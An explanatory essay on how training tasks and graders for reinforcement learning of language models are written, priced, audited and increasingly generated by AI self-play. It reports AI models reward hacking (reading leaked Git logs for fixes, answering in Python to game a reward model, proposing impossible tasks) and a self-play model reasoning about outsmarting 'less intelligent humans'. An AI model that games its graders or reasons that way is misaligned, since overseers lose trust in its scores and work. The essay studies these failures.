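# The Human Role in Designing and Evaluating the Tasks That Train AI

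## From copying human answers to being scored on tasks

Developers train AI language models partly by setting them tasks. A task here means an instruction together with a way of deciding whether, or how well, the model carried it out. For example, a task might combine the instruction "fix this bug" with a set of tests that the repaired program has to pass. People write many of these tasks, build the software that scores the attempts, and judge the work that software can't score. AI systems now do some of each of these jobs, and researchers disagree about which ones people need to keep doing.

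Developers train a model on tasks only after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. A pretrained model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which such a model might follow with "What is the capital of Germany?" Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to make the model useful. Lambert sorts it into three methods, each of which relies on people for something different: demonstration training, learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

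Suppose an online shop lists 20 products per page, and a function calculates how many pages it needs. For 45 products the function returns 2, because it divides 45 by 20 and drops the remainder, so the last five products never appear. Someone who wants a model to learn to fix bugs like this could write the fix, compare two fixes, or write the tests that a fix must pass.

### Writing the fix

In demonstration training, which engineers usually call supervised fine-tuning, a programmer writes the correct repair. Software then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make this exact text more likely, token by token, as the continuation of the bug report. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the body of text is much smaller and more carefully chosen. Developers leave the bug report out of the calculation so that the model learns to write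 answers, not bug reports.

Here the person supplies the whole answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Writing demonstrations is slow, and people can't demonstrate a fix they can't find themselves.

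The demonstrator, though, is now usually an AI model rather than a person. Soon after ChatGPT came out, sets of as few as 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results available, according to Lambert; now, a few years later, large sets of AI-written examples work best for most purposes. *OriGent* (2026) trains a model for hardware engineering to copy another AI model's attempts at the tasks, using only the 8,447 attempts whose final changes pass the tests. It also excludes some steps within those attempts, such as malformed commands, but keeps the steps where the code failed to compile, so that the model learns how to recover from an error.

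### Comparing two fixes

Suppose a shop lists 20 products per page, and there are two candidate fixes for how it counts pages. One divides the number of products by 20 and rounds up, while the other divides, rounds down and adds one. Both give 3 pages for 45 products. For 40 products, rounding up gives 2, but the add-one fix still gives 3, so the shop shows an empty last page. A reviewer who looks at both fixes will pick the one that rounds up, and could do so without being able to write either.

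Learning from human preferences is meant for behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

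So little feedback suffices because a second model learns to predict the choices. This *reward model* assigns a number $r$ to each piece of behaviour, and the difference between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If fix A scores one point above fix B, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a person picks A, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then score any number of new attempts without further human help. These scores are used in reinforcement learning, where the main model makes attempts, receives scores, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

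InstructGPT used this method too. Contractors ranked the model's outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

But the score that drives the training is now a guess about what a person would have said. This makes it a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the judgment that developers want. The data behind the score is also noisy. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and developers sent most comparisons to a single contractor to save money.

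### Writing the tests

A more direct approach to the page-count bug is to have a programmer write two tests, one checking that 45 products give 3 pages and the other checking that 40 products give 2. The broken function fails the 45-product test and passes the 40-product test. The add-one fix does the reverse. Only a fix that rounds up, or does something equivalent, passes both.

Software tasks generally work this way. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model trained for coding and tool use, describes *fail-to-pass* tests, which confirm that the wanted behaviour is missing before a known good fix and present after it, and *pass-to-pass* tests, which check that what already worked still works. The tests enter the environment (the setting in which the model acts, here a copy of the code) only at evaluation, so the model can't read them while it works. The person who writes the tests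 defines success and in principle doesn't need to know how to repair the function, although in practice a reference fix is the usual way to show that the tests can be passed.

This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. It kept the training setup of preference learning but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct response and 0 for anything else. Training used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward worked less well than using the verifiable reward alone.

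The Chinese company DeepSeek then tested how well scoring would work without demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The score depended on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was right, whether code passed a fixed set of test cases, and whether the response followed a simple format. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. DeepSeek's researchers had skipped demonstrations because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would hold the model back, and the result is decent evidence that the model didn't need such examples after pretraining. Pretraining itself still runs on text that people mostly wrote. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling reinforcement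 learning on scored tasks the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025).

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Its score didn't depend on readability, so training didn't encourage it. For the released model, R1, the developers went back to demonstrations, using a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This slightly reduced performance, which they accepted because people prefer reasoning they can follow.

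So developers use verifiable rewards alongside the older methods. Lambert describes a recipe for 2026 models in which developers first train a model on general demonstrations, then make several specialist versions of it with further demonstrations and a great deal of reinforcement learning, and finally merge the specialists' skills into one model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had nine such specialists.

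### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used procedure for improving a model using scores, which R1 also used. The model receives a task, here the bug report and a copy of the shop's code, and makes several separate attempts at it. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has learned. A *grader*, meaning whatever assigns the score, then marks every attempt. For the shop, it runs the two tests and gives 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise.

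The training software next works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others in its group. This number is the attempt's *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the mean score is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. These figures use the population standard deviation, following the definition in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The sample standard deviation,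 which divides by seven instead of eight, would give +1.62 and −0.54. If the tests awarded 10 points instead of 1, as in *Tulu 3*, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

Finally, the software changes the parameters so that the tokens in the two successful attempts become more likely and those in the six failures less likely, in proportion to the advantages. To keep the change small, it caps how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability and penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. The slightly altered model then tries the next batch of tasks.

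A rare success counts for more than a common one. When the pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is $p$, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A single success in eight attempts gets +2.65, while each of seven successes in eight attempts gets +0.38.

If all eight attempts get the same score, whether they all passed or all failed, every $r_i$ equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about groups in which most scores agree, whose contribution shrinks toward zero however many of the attempts were wrong. A human programmer would see from eight failures that something is off, but this procedure learns nothing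 from them because it learns only from differences between scores.

Demonstration training doesn't have this problem, since the model needs only one good fix to imitate. *DeepSeekMath* shows how closely related the methods are by writing them as a single formula, in which each update pushes the model toward a piece of text with a given weight. Demonstration training uses text from outside the model and always gives it a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own text, with a weight that depends on the score and can be negative.

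A task's difficulty therefore only makes sense to its writer relative to a particular model at a particular moment. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that several wanted tasks to have a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success only about 15% of the time, while a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, contains one about 73% of the time.

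The procedure also assigns credit crudely. In its basic form, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a successful attempt included ten minutes of pointless searching through the code, the update makes that searching more likely too. Over many attempts this should average out, provided the searching isn't correlated with success. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step of the reasoning separately, but that requires a grader that can judge single steps, which is harder to build than a pair of tests.

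### Who has to do what

To keep this process running, someone has to:

- set the aims, which means deciding that the model should fix bugs at all, and whether tidy code counts or only working code;
- write the tasks: find or plant a bug, describe it, prepare the environment;
- build the graders, whether those are tests, a reward model, or a list of written criteria (a *rubric*) for an AI judge to apply;
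- judge results wherever no program can, for instance by comparing two fixes that both work;
- audit the whole thing, checking that the tasks are solvable and that high scores go to attempts that really did the job.

In demonstration training, most of the human effort goes into answers. Verifiable rewards move that effort to the tasks and graders, where a small amount of work can be used to train on many attempts. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or more than five million attempts, and no person scored any of them. Mistakes in the tasks and graders can also affect many attempts. If the author of the shop's tests wrongly expects 3 pages for 40 products, the add-one fix passes, the correct fix fails, and every update on that task pushes the model toward the wrong repair.

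This is why tasks need careful auditing. A pass rate of zero might mean that a task is hard or that it is impossible, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees wouldn't trust such a task unless another person had solved it without seeing the answer. The interviewees' most consistent worry was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's author intended. Even sound tests can miss differences in quality, since many solutions may pass while some make better design decisions, as a researcher told Barber and Denain. For example, a fix for the shop that used a separate line of code for every possible product count would pass, but no reviewer would accept it.

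The idea that the person's side of training deserves its own engineering is older than these methods. *A New Paradigm for Building Machine Learning Systems* (Simard, Amershi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a discipline called *machine teaching*, which tries to make the teacher more productive, whereas machine learning research tries to make the learner better. The paper described teaching as a form of programming, in which a teacher adds knowledge, trains and tests much as a programmer edits code, compiles and tests. These teachers mostly labelled examples for classifiers, such as web pages that were or weren't about gardening, and one difficulty was that they changed their minds about what belonged in the category. With verifiable rewards, the analogy has become nearly literal, since the tests used to train a model to fix the shop's bug are themselves a program.

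### Three meanings of "central"

People who argue about whether humans should stay central to AI training can mean three different things by "central": how much of the work people do (labour), who can change or stop the process (authority), or whose judgment counts as correct (the standard).

In the shop example, labour is the hours spent writing bug reports and tests. Authority belongs to whoever can withdraw a bad task or halt the training run. The standard is reflected in small decisions, such as whether a shop with no products should have zero pages or one empty page. Neither is wrong in itself, and the model will learn whichever answer the tests require.

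People were involved throughout InstructGPT's training, but the labour, the authority and the standard for a good answer did not all come from the same group. Contractors did most of the labour, while researchers had the authority to write the labelling instructions and settle edge cases in a shared chat room. A contractor could spend months supplying judgments that shaped the model and have no say in what it was for. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the standard mixed the preferences of the contractors, the researchers and the OpenAI customers whose prompts they used. They don't claim that any of these groups was the right source.

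*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, separates labour, authority and the standard in another way. Its developers trained a model to be less harmful without any human labels for harms. People wrote a short list of principles, and an AI model did the judging. Human labour on that part of the training fell to almost nothing, while authority stayed with the developers, who could change the objective without collecting new labels. It is less clear who set the standard, because people wrote the principles but the AI model interpreted them in each case. A fall in the number of human labels is therefore evidence about labour, but not about who holds authority or sets the standard.

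In training R1, DeepSeek's developers relied more on a model to set the standard, at least for general helpfulness. They had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses four times each, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear result. They then trained a reward model on those results, so DeepSeek-V3's choices defined which answers counted as more helpful. The developers still decided how much to use this reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that longer training on this kind of reward could lead to reward hacking, and the developers restricted it to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

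## How people write training tasks

A programmer could write the page-count task and its two tests in under an hour. Developers now also want models that can do office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. These tasks take longer to build because they need both someone who knows the work and an engineer who can make a realistic copy of the software. Barber and Denain's interviewees said office tasks had become a major growth area, after mathematics and coding.

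### One task from idea to retirement

Suppose the online shop sometimes pays a supplier's invoice twice, and an accountant wants to write a training task about finding these double payments.

Developers tend to request a task like this when they find a weakness in a model. Lawfare reported in September 2026 that they run experiments to see what their model still can't do, then go back to their suppliers for material to fill the gap. The accountant doesn't need to know how training works. A founder told Barber and Denain that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting matter more than machine-learning skills. A researcher thought that a very heavy user of AI coding tools might find the models' limits better than an AI researcher could.

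The accountant first writes the instruction: "List every invoice that the shop paid twice in March, and give the total overpaid." The wording affects what the model can learn. If the instruction asked only how many invoices the shop had paid twice, and the answer was three, a model could guess correctly, and training would reward the guess.

Then the accountant makes up a ledger of 400 payments and plants three double payments in it, of $700, $650 and $600. The second $600 payment has a typing error in the invoice number. The ledger also contains payments for two genuine orders from one supplier, for $500 each. A model that looks for repeated invoice numbers will miss the $600 double payment and report $1,350, while a model that looks for repeated amounts from the same supplier will report $2,450. A model has to look more closely at the near-matches to reach the right answer, $1,950.

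An engineer loads the ledger into a copy of the shop's accounting software, which becomes the environment. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that software engineers build the environment, while contractors from the relevant profession design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them. They say a copy of a website often costs about $20,000. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of something as complex as Slack, the workplace chat program. But one copy can support hundreds of tasks, and a $20,000 copy used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each. A cheap copy is a waste of money if it doesn't work, and a lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy, useless copies in circulation.

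The grader for this task can be a short program that compares the model's list and total with the accountant's. It should accept the invoices in any order, and the model mustn't be able to find the answers lying around in the environment. This second requirement is easy to get wrong. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two thirds of the training environments that the Chinese company Xiaomi released with MiMo v2.6 had leaks in their Git logs, which record past changes to code. A model that reads such a log may find the repair there instead of working it out. (CMLKevin and Sun want to audit environments for Chinese developers, so they have an interest in the problem being large, and they give the figure without a method.)

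Next, a second accountant does what people in the industry call a *blind solve*, attempting the task without seeing the answer. Suppose this accountant reports $1,300, having left out the $650 payment because the supplier refunded it a week later. That reading is sensible because the instruction never mentioned refunds, so the first accountant adds a sentence saying how to treat them. Without the blind solve, the grader would have failed every attempt that read the instruction this way.

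The model then tries the task, usually dozens of times. If it nearly always succeeds, the accountant can add more typing errors or split the payments across two ledgers. If it never succeeds, the accountant can make the task easier or save it for a stronger model.

### Choosing the difficulty

For a task that the grader marks simply as passed or failed, the chance that all the attempts in a group get the same score, and so teach the model nothing, depends on the pass rate $p$ and the number of attempts $G$:

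$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that all the attempts pass, and the second is the chance that they all fail. For a hard task, only the second term matters.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% | 8% |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | about 0 | about 0 |

This helps explain the minimum success rate of 2 to 3% that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned, which they also described as at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, a developer who pays for 64 attempts will get no successes 94% of the time.

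The formula also shows that a model with a true pass rate of 4.6% will fail all 64 attempts about one time in twenty. So even after a successful blind solve, an author who sees 64 failures can't tell whether the task is still too hard for the model or the model can solve it occasionally.

A task's pass rate rises as the model improves, so developers want tasks with a range of difficulty. One person who spoke to Barber and Denain suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. Training on the easier tasks can improve the model enough that it sometimes solves the 0% tasks, which then provide a training signal too.

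A developer might drop a task as too easy once the model passes it about 70% of the time, presumably because the model has less left to learn from it and the same computing time could go to a harder task. The formula doesn't explain this cutoff, since 64 attempts at a 70% pass rate will almost never all get the same score.

The accountant's work can remain useful after the task is retired. Kourabi and Patel report that developers reuse environments for later models and feed records of earlier attempts back into other stages of training. Successful attempts can also serve as demonstrations. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers who trail the leaders tend to be more interested in this use, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Suppliers often don't know which use a customer intends.

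### Who builds the tasks, and at what price

Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and got written answers from nine more, across environment startups, newer labs and the leading developers. The sample is small, and some of the interviewees sell the product they described, but there's little other public information about prices.

Most task builders work for one of four kinds of organization. Specialist startups build environments and little else; Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees. Larger data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now sell environments as well. One founder told Barber and Denain that these suppliers' advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. AI developers also build tasks in-house, which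 avoids the suppliers' margins and keeps training priorities secret. Some software companies work with developers on tasks that involve their own products, whose odd cases they know best. Four US companies hold more than 75% of the market, according to an industry count that Lawfare cites.

Interviewees agreed that tasks cost roughly $200 to $2,000 each. Especially complex software tasks can reach $20,000, but this is rare. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a licence that lets the supplier sell the same task to other developers. Price is therefore not a direct measure of quality, since the same task could cost $400 under a non-exclusive licence and $2,000 with exclusive rights.

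Suppliers struggle most with making more tasks without lowering their quality. A founder called this the number one bottleneck, and said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a newer lab worried about how to motivate contractors and make sure they weren't "just using LLMs" to write the tasks. The accountant's example helps explain why checking takes so much work. A reviewer can't see the refund problem by reading the instruction, so somebody has to redo the accounting.

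### The argument for expensive tasks

In August 2025 the startup Mechanize argued that developers should pay much more per task. Mechanize builds software-engineering tasks for AI developers, so it stood to gain if they agreed. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the cost of the computing that a developer spends on each task:

$$500{,}000\ \text{tokens} \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{tokens}} \times 64\ \text{attempts} = \$480$$

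The $15 is what customers then paid for a million tokens of output from xAI's Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues treat it as the income a developer gives up by using its computers for training. They projected the 500,000 tokens per attempt from an estimated average of about 100,000 at the time, which they expected to grow fivefold in a year. They also assume that each task is used five times, since developers reuse tasks across trial and final runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

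Saving a few hundred dollars on a task could therefore waste more than that on computing. Suppose that half the computing spent on a careless task is wasted, but only a tenth of the computing spent on a careful one. The careful task saves 40% of $2,400, or $960, so a developer should be willing to pay up to $960 more for it. The no-signal formula implies that very hard tasks also waste money. At $480 per group of 64 attempts, getting one group that teaches the model something costs about $660 on average when the pass rate is 2%, and about $7,700 when it is 0.1%.

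These inputs are uncertain, though. An estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, put the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's figures imply a similar number of attempts (320 over five uses) but $7.50 for each. A commenter on the blog thought the lower estimate was 10 or even 100 times too low. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold per year, which could cancel out the growth in the length of attempts. But developers keep moving to harder tasks, so their bills may never reflect the saving.

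I think a bigger problem is the step from good tasks to expensive ones.

Expensive computing is a reason to want tasks that work, but it justifies paying for human hours only if no cheaper method produces tasks that work equally well. Erdil and colleagues largely assume that none does, describing automatic generation as a way to get more tasks but with weaker signals and less variety.

They also made a forecast that can now be checked. They expected that within about a year, developers would favour quality over quantity and spend a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models. Developers would move away from automatically generated tasks, and from cheap tasks written by large numbers of low-paid contractors, towards tasks written by full-time experts who spend months building context. The Redwood estimate's author agreed with the direction but thought the forecast overstated average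 spending by a factor of ten or more.

Total spending has grown. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and by September 2026 Lawfare put developers' spending at billions of dollars annually. Interviewees' concern with quality also fits the forecast. But the typical price in early 2026 was still $200 to $2,000, and there is little evidence since then. In November 2026 a listing on the job site OpenTrain AI offered $300 per accepted task for testing how AI agents handle security threats. That is the writer's pay, and a developer would pay more because the supplier would add the cost of checking and a margin.

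The predicted move away from automation hasn't happened, as far as anyone outside the labs can tell. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost about $49 million. Kourabi and Patel expect that the leading labs also automate this work. Developers also still use large pools of contractors, although many of these contractors are well paid.

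### The people who write them

Mercor shows how large these pools have become. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company was paying experts about $2 million a day, at an average of $86 an hour, and had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. That is about $133 per contractor per day, or an hour and a half of work at the January average, so for most of them this can't be a steady full-time job.

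Fortune found listings with hourly rates from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. In November, *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reported that platforms were still recruiting specialists at $100 an hour or more. The workers include professionals facing layoffs, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and new graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026).

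Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work for *You Could Be Next*, a Verge feature excerpted by Longreads. Some write prompts and the rubrics for scoring the answers, while others check those rubrics or write an ideal answer. Some also write out every step they took to reach that answer. Mercor also has teams of lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents for it, such as the meeting notes and forecasts of a mining firm considering entering the data-centre business. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails, which workers call *stumpers*. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes journalists' work as close to editing, since they judge whether a text is clear and accurate.

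The work can stop at any moment. One woman Dzieza interviewed had been on a project for two days when Mercor paused it, then cancelled it a few days later. Another was among about 5,000 people tagging videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor ended the project and invited them to a new one, which was the same job at $16. In Longreads (2026), a television worker describes losing access to a project's software, chat channel and documents with "No warning. No explanation." Some people earn a lot from the work, including a playwright who told Dzieza of making $10,000 a month. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that the company offers project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

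Some of the instability comes from how developers buy tasks. A developer might order a batch of chemistry tasks, then pause the project while it tests how they affect the model. It may then request slightly different tasks, ask only for organic chemists, or order nothing more. The supplier often gets little notice, and keeps more contractors available than it needs so that it can restart quickly.

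Contractors usually don't know whose model they are training. Managers call the developer "the client", and if workers find out who it is, confidentiality agreements forbid them to tell even their colleagues. Like InstructGPT's contractors, these workers have no say in how the developer uses their judgments.

These conditions also make the quality problem worse. One retail expert's time limit for writing each stumper was cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The expert switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to write a prompt that neither could answer, then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. Suppliers forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. It's hard to know how common this is, but it means the money paid to contractors overstates how much of the work people do themselves.

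### Whether the work will last

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, expects demand for this work to continue for as long as people can do things that AI agents can't. Mercor sells expert labour to AI developers, and this argument is also its reply to people who doubt that its market will last. In *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine*, Foody (2025) supports the argument with an anecdote about 100 people who looked for mistakes that a leading agent made while using a tool. At first everyone could find some, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and set tasks that would take a person more than ten hours, and all 100 could contribute again.

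Mercor's growth is decent evidence for the argument so far. Models improved a great deal between January and August 2026, while the company's daily payments to contractors roughly doubled. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced an investment that valued Mercor at $20 billion, and described a growing business with ordinary companies that want to test and train models on their own procedures. There may also be plenty of work that nobody has turned into tasks yet. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 US occupations include a task covered by at least five prompts in its collection of AI tests. But agents may be able to do work that the tests don't cover, so the map doesn't show how much of that work is beyond them.

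The trend in the story about the 100 people could also hurt Mercor, because longer tasks cost more to write and check. At $86 an hour, a single blind solve of a ten-hour task costs $860. If people have to write longer tasks each time the models improve, human-written tasks will keep getting more expensive, and developers will have more reason to look for alternatives.

Overall demand can also remain strong while some people run out of things to teach the models. A linguist told Dzieza about submitting three or four rubrics a week until late 2025, when the models became so hard to stump that submitting even one took luck. The project ended, and the new listings were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. The linguist had been out of work for five months when Dzieza's feature appeared.

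Foody also assumes that a person has to write any task an agent can't do, but making a problem can be much easier than solving it. A program can break working code by flipping a condition, and the existing tests will show whether a model has repaired it. People may also have a part in tasks that agents can already do. An agent could find every double payment in the shop's ledger and still need someone to decide whether the refunded one counts.

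## Training tasks written by AI systems

A program that flips conditions in working code can generate endless repair tasks, but they all resemble one another. For more variety, developers ask language models to write the tasks. However, a model's answers are unreliable for tasks it can't yet solve, and it learns little if it writes only tasks it solves easily.

### Proposing and solving

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) got around this for small programming puzzles by using Python to compute the answers. The same model writes the tasks as the *proposer* and attempts them as the *solver*. This is a form of *self-play*, the method that earlier produced superhuman players of Go. Running the code determines whether an answer is right, just as the rules of Go determine who has won.

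Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to supply whichever one is missing. For example, the solver might get the repaired version of the shop's page-count function with the input 45 and have to predict the output, 3. Or it might get the function with the output 3 and have to find an input. Any number from 41 to 60 is right, so the grader runs the function on the solver's number instead of comparing it with the proposer's. In the third kind of puzzle, the solver gets a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write the function. The other half serve as hidden tests, which catch a function that only reproduces the visible pairs.

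For the first two kinds of puzzle, one round of training goes like this:

1. The proposer receives a few earlier puzzles and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program. The puzzle survives if the program returns something without an error, avoids a list of packages that could do damage, and gives the same output on a second run. That output becomes the answer.
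3. The solver attempts the puzzle several times. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
4. The proposer gets a score that depends on $\bar{r}$, the share of attempts that were correct.
5. The training software updates the model on both sets of scores.

The proposer's score is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

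A puzzle scores 0.875 if the solver gets it right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 if the solver gets it right seven times. A puzzle the solver never gets right scores zero. Without that rule, the proposer would do best by writing programs too long for the solver to follow.

Zhao and colleagues started with a coding model of 7 billion parameters and a single example program, a function that returns whatever it receives. Self-play, in which the model trained on tasks it wrote itself, raised its average over coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on problems collected by people used 57,000 of them and averaged 48.6. In mathematics, however, three of the four models trained on collected mathematics problems scored higher than the self-play model. When the researchers started from Meta's Llama model instead, self-play gained 3.2 points, while training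 on collected problems gained 4.5.

Training the proposer contributed little. In an experiment on a related model, the average was 46.8 with the full method and 45.4 when only the solver learned. Removing the earlier puzzles from the proposer's prompt had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8. So variety seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to judge difficulty, at least for puzzles this small.

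The Llama version occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". A few such passages from a small model are weak evidence, but Zhao and colleagues concluded that self-play still needs oversight, even though it needs fewer human-written tasks.

The method depends heavily on using Python to check the work. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar loop at Meta on open-ended instructions, with a reward model scoring the answers instead. The proposer received more reward the worse the solver did, even when the request was impossible. After 1,000 rounds it was writing requests for instructions to build a working submarine using only a 12-litre scuba tank of air. Some runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver got high scores by answering most requests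 in Python code, whether or not they involved programming.

Adding a second score fixed this. The original model marked each exchange against seven yes-or-no criteria that the researchers wrote, such as whether the instruction was clear. The trained model then won 40.6% of comparisons with its starting version, while a model trained on an existing set of instructions won 40.9%.

### Tasks that begin with exploration

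Unlike a programming puzzle, which needs only Python, an office task depends on what is already in the office. An AI system proposing a task to find double payments in a shop's ledger can't tell whether there are any unless it has looked at the ledger. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) address this by having the system carry out each task before setting it.

One of the test environments is AppWorld, a collection of simulated apps for tasks such as playing music, making payments and keeping to-do lists. The proposer gets up to 40 turns. It first explores the apps, then declares a task and does it, marking each meaningful step as a subtask, and finally writes the instruction. Software saves the state of the apps at every marked step and at the end. The solver, initially a copy of the same model, then starts from the same point as the proposer and gets only the instruction.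 The grader compares the solver's changes with the changes in the saved state, so nobody has to write a test.

A solver scores 1 if it reaches the final state, and otherwise scores the fraction of the saved subtasks that it reached. Partial credit lets a group of failed attempts have different scores, which avoids some of the no-signal cases described earlier. By the end of training, 22% of attempts scored zero, compared with 39% in a version without subtasks.

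The tasks became more elaborate as training went on. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, an early proposer picked up a spoon, failed to put it in a cabinet, put it in a drawer instead, and set the task "Put a spoon in the drawer." A later proposer took a plate from a cabinet, cooled it in the fridge, saved that as a subtask, and put the plate back.

The proposer's reward for difficulty is $1 - |2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the share of eight solver attempts that succeed. It differs noticeably from the rule in Absolute Zero:

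| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | Explorer-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero favours tasks that the solver rarely completes, while Explorer-Zero favours tasks that it completes half the time. Explorer-Zero's choice is safer when each attempt takes a lot of compute. With 16 attempts per task, the number that Liu and colleagues used, a solver that passes a task one time in eight will fail all 16 attempts about 12% of the time.

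Neither rule distinguishes hard tasks from unclear ones. Suppose a proposer sets the double-payment task without mentioning refunds, and half of the solver's attempts count the refunded payment. The task would earn the maximum difficulty reward of 1, even though a second accountant would have sent it back. Absolute Zero mostly avoids this problem because a program and an input leave no room for interpretation, but instructions in ordinary English are often ambiguous.

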